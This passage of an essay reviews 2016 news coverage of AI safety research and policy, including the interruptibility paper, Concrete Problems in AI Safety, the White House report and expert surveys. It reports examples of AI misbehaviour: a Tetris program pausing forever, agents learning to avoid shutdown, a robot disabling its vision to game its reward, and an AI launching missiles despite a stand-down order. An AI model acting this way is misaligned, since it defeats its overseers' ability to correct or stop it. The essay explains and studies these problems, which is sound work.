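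Popular Science also cited a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing, as did The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* (2016). This example illustrates a different problem from the one Orseau and Armstrong studied, because the program exploited a badly chosen reward, while they assumed the reward was correct.

The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the research was about "ensuring that humans will always stay in charge of machines", though no theorem about Q-learning can ensure that. Further down, the article repeated more measured comments from BBC interviews. Orseau had said it was "sane to be concerned" but that, given what was known so far, people did not need to worry. Noel Sharkey, an AI expert at the University of Sheffield, thought a program that could detect its own errors and stop itself would be better than a kill switch, and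 said Tay would have benefited from more of this self-monitoring.

Some of the articles with the least promising headlines were fairly accurate. TechRadar's *Don't panic* joked about a robot army marching on the world's capitals, but also told readers that AI systems should not want to disable the button. It also mentioned the problem of scheduled interruptions, which a machine can anticipate. International Business Times' *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge [sic] AI systems* quoted the warehouse example and Orseau and Armstrong's own explanation of safe interruptibility.

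El Mhamdi and colleagues called the description of the work as Google's big red button "misleading", because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch. This criticism of the headlines is right, but Orseau and Armstrong had chosen the phrase themselves. "The big red button" is in the second sentence of their abstract, before any mention of rewards, and "superintelligent" is in their introduction. The University of Oxford's announcement, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, didn't mention a button and described a way of interrupting learning agents repeatedly. Reporters can fairly share the blame for the label with the researchers, but the claim that Google had built something was the reporters' own.

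El Mhamdi and colleagues also showed why a working switch is not enough when several machines learn together. In their example, Adam and Bob are in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often interrupts his car by braking, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam is afraid to brake even in snow, although his brake still works.

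Giving each car a safely interruptible method designed for a single learner does not solve this, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it can help to signal to every agent when any of them has been stopped, so that each can discard those steps and learn from the rest.

Their remark that a kill switch is technically easy has held up less well. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were building emergency brakes, but that there was "no actual red button" because powerful systems run across many computers.

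### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Two weeks after the button stories, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the public discussion of AI accidents less dramatic. Olah (2016), announcing their paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion of safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative". In the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that accidents can be explained without invoking superintelligence. They defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour resulting from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

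| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, because its reward is for finding no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
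| Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains many other things it could break. Penalising every change to the office would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better rule would penalise only differences from how the office would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box.

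Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts the distinct outcomes an agent can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the agent almost no influence, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Amodei and colleagues presented such proposals as starting points and suggested experiments for each of the five problems.

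MIRI noted in its newsletter that Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review had covered the paper. In other coverage, the cleaning robot example made the subject less frightening. CIOL's *Google researching on how to build an honest robot* opened with a robot that breaks two vases and a lamp while dusting the house. The example has little to do with honesty, but it gives a fair idea of side effects. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put their bunker plans away, but pointed out that a robot that learns by experiment, unlike software, "can actually kill someone".

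Other reporters added the apocalyptic scenarios that the paper had left out. Gizmodo pretended to be puzzled that the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". HuffPost UK's *Google's AI Research Team Outline Five Questions Every Robot Needs To Answer* began with robots that "eventually enslave us", although it correctly understood the paper as a response to press stories about rogue AI. It also called the paper "definitive" and turned the five research problems into a test that every robot should pass before being considered safe. No robot could have passed, because nobody had solved the five problems.

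By then, the press was treating the kill switch as an established fact. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* introduced the new paper by recalling that DeepMind and Oxford had announced a partnership to develop "a kill switch for rogue AI systems". The article also reported, as the jokes about vases did not, that the researchers expected these minor problems to become much more important as machines improved.

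That expectation is the main reason to doubt that the fears were mundane. The broken vase and Russell's disabled off switch have the same cause, a goal that leaves out something people care about, and the damage depends on what the machine can do. Engadget at least allowed for this by writing "for now". The press still covered *Concrete Problems* better than *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Engadget, Gizmodo and HuffPost UK all listed its five problems, which were probably easier to report accurately than a proof about what a robot learns when someone stops it.

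## What companies, experts and the White House told the press

People from companies appeared in almost two-thirds of the newspaper articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, so reporters could often pass on what the industry wanted the public to think about AI risk. In the summer of 2016 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in a statement quoted in MIRI's newsletter that doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration", but that AI thrived only in narrow, repetitive tasks. "The right course is not to panic—it's to get to work," he said, and he gave research on interrupting AI systems as one example. For the rest of the year, many company representatives, officials and researchers also treated superintelligence as distant and directed attention to nearer problems.

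### Five companies and a promise not to lobby

On September 28 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprinted their joint press release, in which they said the partnership aimed to "advance public understanding" of AI and "formulate best practices". The companies promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics to join the board. DeepMind (2016) expected the best practices to cover some of the most important ethical issues in the field.

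Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the companies were responding to fears that AI would take over the world. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he called many of those fears "completely overblown" and suggested that the group talk about lost jobs and discrimination in lending.

An industry that writes its own best practices can also give governments a reason not to regulate it. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* came close to this subject when it reported that "for the moment at least" the partnership would not lobby governments, but voluntary standards can discourage legislation without any lobbying. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* noted that the companies were investing "untold billions" in AI and would pay for the group themselves. It mentioned their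 profit motives only to set them aside, in a sentence that also called the planned group "fiercely independent".

### 161 replies to the White House

The White House had already asked the public for advice. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dated June 27, listed eleven topics, including "the safety and control issues for AI". People had until July 22 to reply in no more than 2,000 words. The office received 161 responses and released them on September 6, as Felten and Lyons announced in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

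MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collected passages on safety and the long term. Tim Day, of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. But Nate Soares, of MIRI, explained that the researchers worried a machine might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people intended, which had little to do with consciousness. Day's objection applies to the films but doesn't answer this argument, which Russell also makes.

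Industry was not uniformly reassuring. Manuel Beltran, of Boeing, wrote that AI with general, human-like intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

Two professional societies complained about the press. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said the media focused on big successes and failures, science fiction and the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". Stephen Smith, of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that successes like AlphaGo's had given people the false impression that machines had general intelligence.

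Yet Smith also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and cited high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger. He too worried about loss of control, but in systems that already existed.

Soares took the long-term danger seriously but advised against broad regulation. The White House said the people who replied generally advised against it too.

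### "Little impact on current policy"

On October 12 the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report distinguished narrow AI, which handles a particular kind of task such as translation or playing games, from general AI, a "notional" future system that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The covering letter called machines with such broad intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

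The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that for the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. But it thought prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence.

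This is a reasonable argument if the danger is decades away, since better testing and security help in either case. It is weaker if the danger could arrive sooner, and the council's footnotes give little support for a firm timescale. One gives expert estimates for general AI that range from 2030, then 14 years off, to centuries away. Another cites a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

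To get some warning, the council recommended monitoring AI for milestones. Researchers had suggested three kinds:

- **Broader tasks:** for example, a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- **Unified methods:** a single method that does work for which AI previously needed several.
- **Specific technical problems:** above all transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to new tasks. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster to write poetry in Russian.

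Most of the council's discussion of harm concerned existing systems. The council cited ProPublica's evidence of biased risk scores and a program that captioned some photographs of dark-skinned people "gorilla" despite performing well in tests. It also quoted all five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates with a cleaning robot.

The White House released a companion plan for federally funded AI research at the same time. The council left most of the discussion of jobs to a December report, but it already expected automation to harm lower-wage jobs most and possibly widen the wage gap. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had said in July that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

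News accounts of the October report were brief, and some were misleading. *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (Conditt, 2016) summarised the report fairly for Engadget's readers, including the point that general AI was decades away. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, emphasised economic growth and social benefits. Scientific American introduced its interview with Etzioni by describing the report as preparation for "a future when machines can think like humans", a prospect the council thought should have little influence on policy. MIRI, which wanted more research on the long-term risks, called the report "very promising" and highlighted the recommendation to invest in such research.

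### Obama's interview with Wired

Wired published its interview with Obama on the same day as the report. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and, according to MIT News, had chosen Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. They had met at the White House in August, and Wired's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated.

Obama made much the same distinction as the council but called narrow AI "specialized". The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quoted him as saying that general AI belonged to science fiction, in which computers decide that people aren't useful and end up "drugging us to keep us fat and happy". His science advisers had given him the impression that this was still "a reasonably long way away".

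Specialised AI was already used in medicine, transport and the electricity supply. Obama thought it could generate enormous prosperity, but also eliminate jobs, increase inequality and suppress wages. He was also concerned about the values that engineers would build into it. He asked who would set the rules for a self-driving car that could avoid hitting a pedestrian only by swerving into a wall, which could kill its passenger.

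Obama's most alarming example was an algorithm with orders to "penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles". A reader quoted the passage beneath Schneier's *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016). Obama said that if this were the algorithm's only job, and it was self-teaching and really effective, "then you've got problems". The danger here is misuse, which doesn't require general intelligence. Wired also ran a separate story, which OODA Loop excerpted, under the headline "Obama's concerned an AI could hack America's nukes", which leaves out the person who gives the order.

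Obama did not dismiss superintelligence. MIRI reported that he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. He reasoned that if general intelligence took three or five decades to arrive, future generations would see it coming and "figure it out". That would work only if progress was gradual and visible, but the council had warned that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to monitor.

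Other outlets chose different parts of the conversation for their headlines. Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, wrote in Inverse that computers "drugging us" were a long way off. SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial 'white male' intelligence and the kinks that make us human* (2016) highlighted Ito's remark about the people who build AI. Futurism's *Obama* (2016) said that "synthetic intelligence" would totally transform the future.

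Madanapalle (2016) put Obama's concern about values in the headline of a Firstpost article, *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*. But the summary beneath it included the claim that "we might have general AI soon", which contradicts what Obama said. None of these headlines mentioned jobs or wages, although Crosbie and the Washington Examiner both covered jobs further down.

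### What 80 experts said about superintelligence

Etzioni was on the 17-member panel behind *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which Stanford published in September as the first of a planned series of studies on AI's effects on society. The same month, MIT Technology Review published his article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He objected to headlines such as Newsweek's "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out", and attributed many of them to Bostrom's influence.

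Bostrom had combined four surveys, in which respondents put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Etzioni complained that the respondents included people at a conference in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. To get what he considered a better sample, he had AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field.

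The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Only 80 fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of people follow:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
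| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of the respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That does not support his headline, because only the 20 fellows who answered "never" ruled out a threat from superintelligence. The other 60 expected it to arrive, and the survey had no question about whether it would be dangerous. Russell, who spent much of that year warning about superintelligence, was one of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years".

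Dafoe and Russell made this objection in their reply, and pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Bostrom did ask about the consequences when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence about a threat, but the figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it doesn't show how many researchers feared for humanity's survival.

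Etzioni's article was more careful than its headline. He listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI and admitted that surveys have limited scientific value. By 2019 the article had a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Descriptions of the survey became less accurate as Etzioni and reporters repeated them. He told Scientific American that he had asked when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", a much lower standard than the superintelligence the survey had asked about. A fellow could have expected human-level AI in 20 years and superintelligence in 40. The interviewer had also used the term "human-level AI" and did not question Etzioni's wording.

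*The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), published in Inverse, reported the percentages correctly under the advice "Step 1: Chill." But it also quoted Etzioni's view that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more. Etzioni complained to Scientific American that when Hawking, Musk and Gates warn of catastrophe, their "eventually" or "could" doesn't reach the public, and his own caveats had been lost in the same way.

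### Machines that are too dumb

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that people were worried about the wrong kind of machine. His paper *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), drafted in June 2016, objected to the idea that AI will climb a single scale of intelligence until it passes humans. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and AI systems are brilliant in one narrow area and useless elsewhere. AlphaGo, for example, could beat Lee Sedol at Go but needed a person to move the stones.

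Bundy said the danger was that people would see such a performance and assume the machine was clever in other ways. They might then trust a medical program with a disease it has no information about. He wanted AI systems to recognise when a task was beyond their competence and warn users.

Bundy thought that dumb machines threatened individuals rather than humanity, with the exception of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. It was a system to shoot down Soviet missiles from space within seconds, too fast for a person to check the decision. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm could start the nuclear war that the initiative was meant to prevent.

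The exception weakens his title, since a nuclear war would threaten humanity whether or not the machine that started it was intelligent. The distinction between smart and dumb machines also doesn't resolve Russell's concern. The coffee robot is dangerous because it is very good at getting coffee and dumb about what people value.

An October commentary on The Conversation had the same difficulty. It blamed "industry-fuelled hype" for the talk of doomsday and said that technology leaders are flattered by the idea of holding humanity's fate in their hands. It argued that AI was more likely to fail through incompetence than malice. It gave the example of an AI in charge of nuclear missiles that mistakes an accident for an attack. The president orders it to stand down, but the AI takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches anyway. The AI in this example is incompetent,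 but it is also a machine that people cannot stop.

### The forecasts ten years later

None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right, since no AI is yet much smarter than the best people in practically every field.

The scepticism about general AI has held up less well. In 2016 Etzioni told Scientific American that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, now do this routinely. They also translate, write software and compose poetry in Russian, so AI has largely reached two of the White House's milestones, unified methods and transfer learning. It has not reached the other, because no robot can do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person.

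Bundy predicted a "zoo" of machines, each with intelligence suited to its own task, but the leading systems of late 2026 are general-purpose. His warning about misplaced trust has proved more accurate, because these systems still give wrong answers that sound confident.

The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036 and Etzioni's 25-year forecast until 2041, so both could still prove correct. Obama had imagined the signs of general intelligence appearing over three to five decades, but many appeared within a decade.
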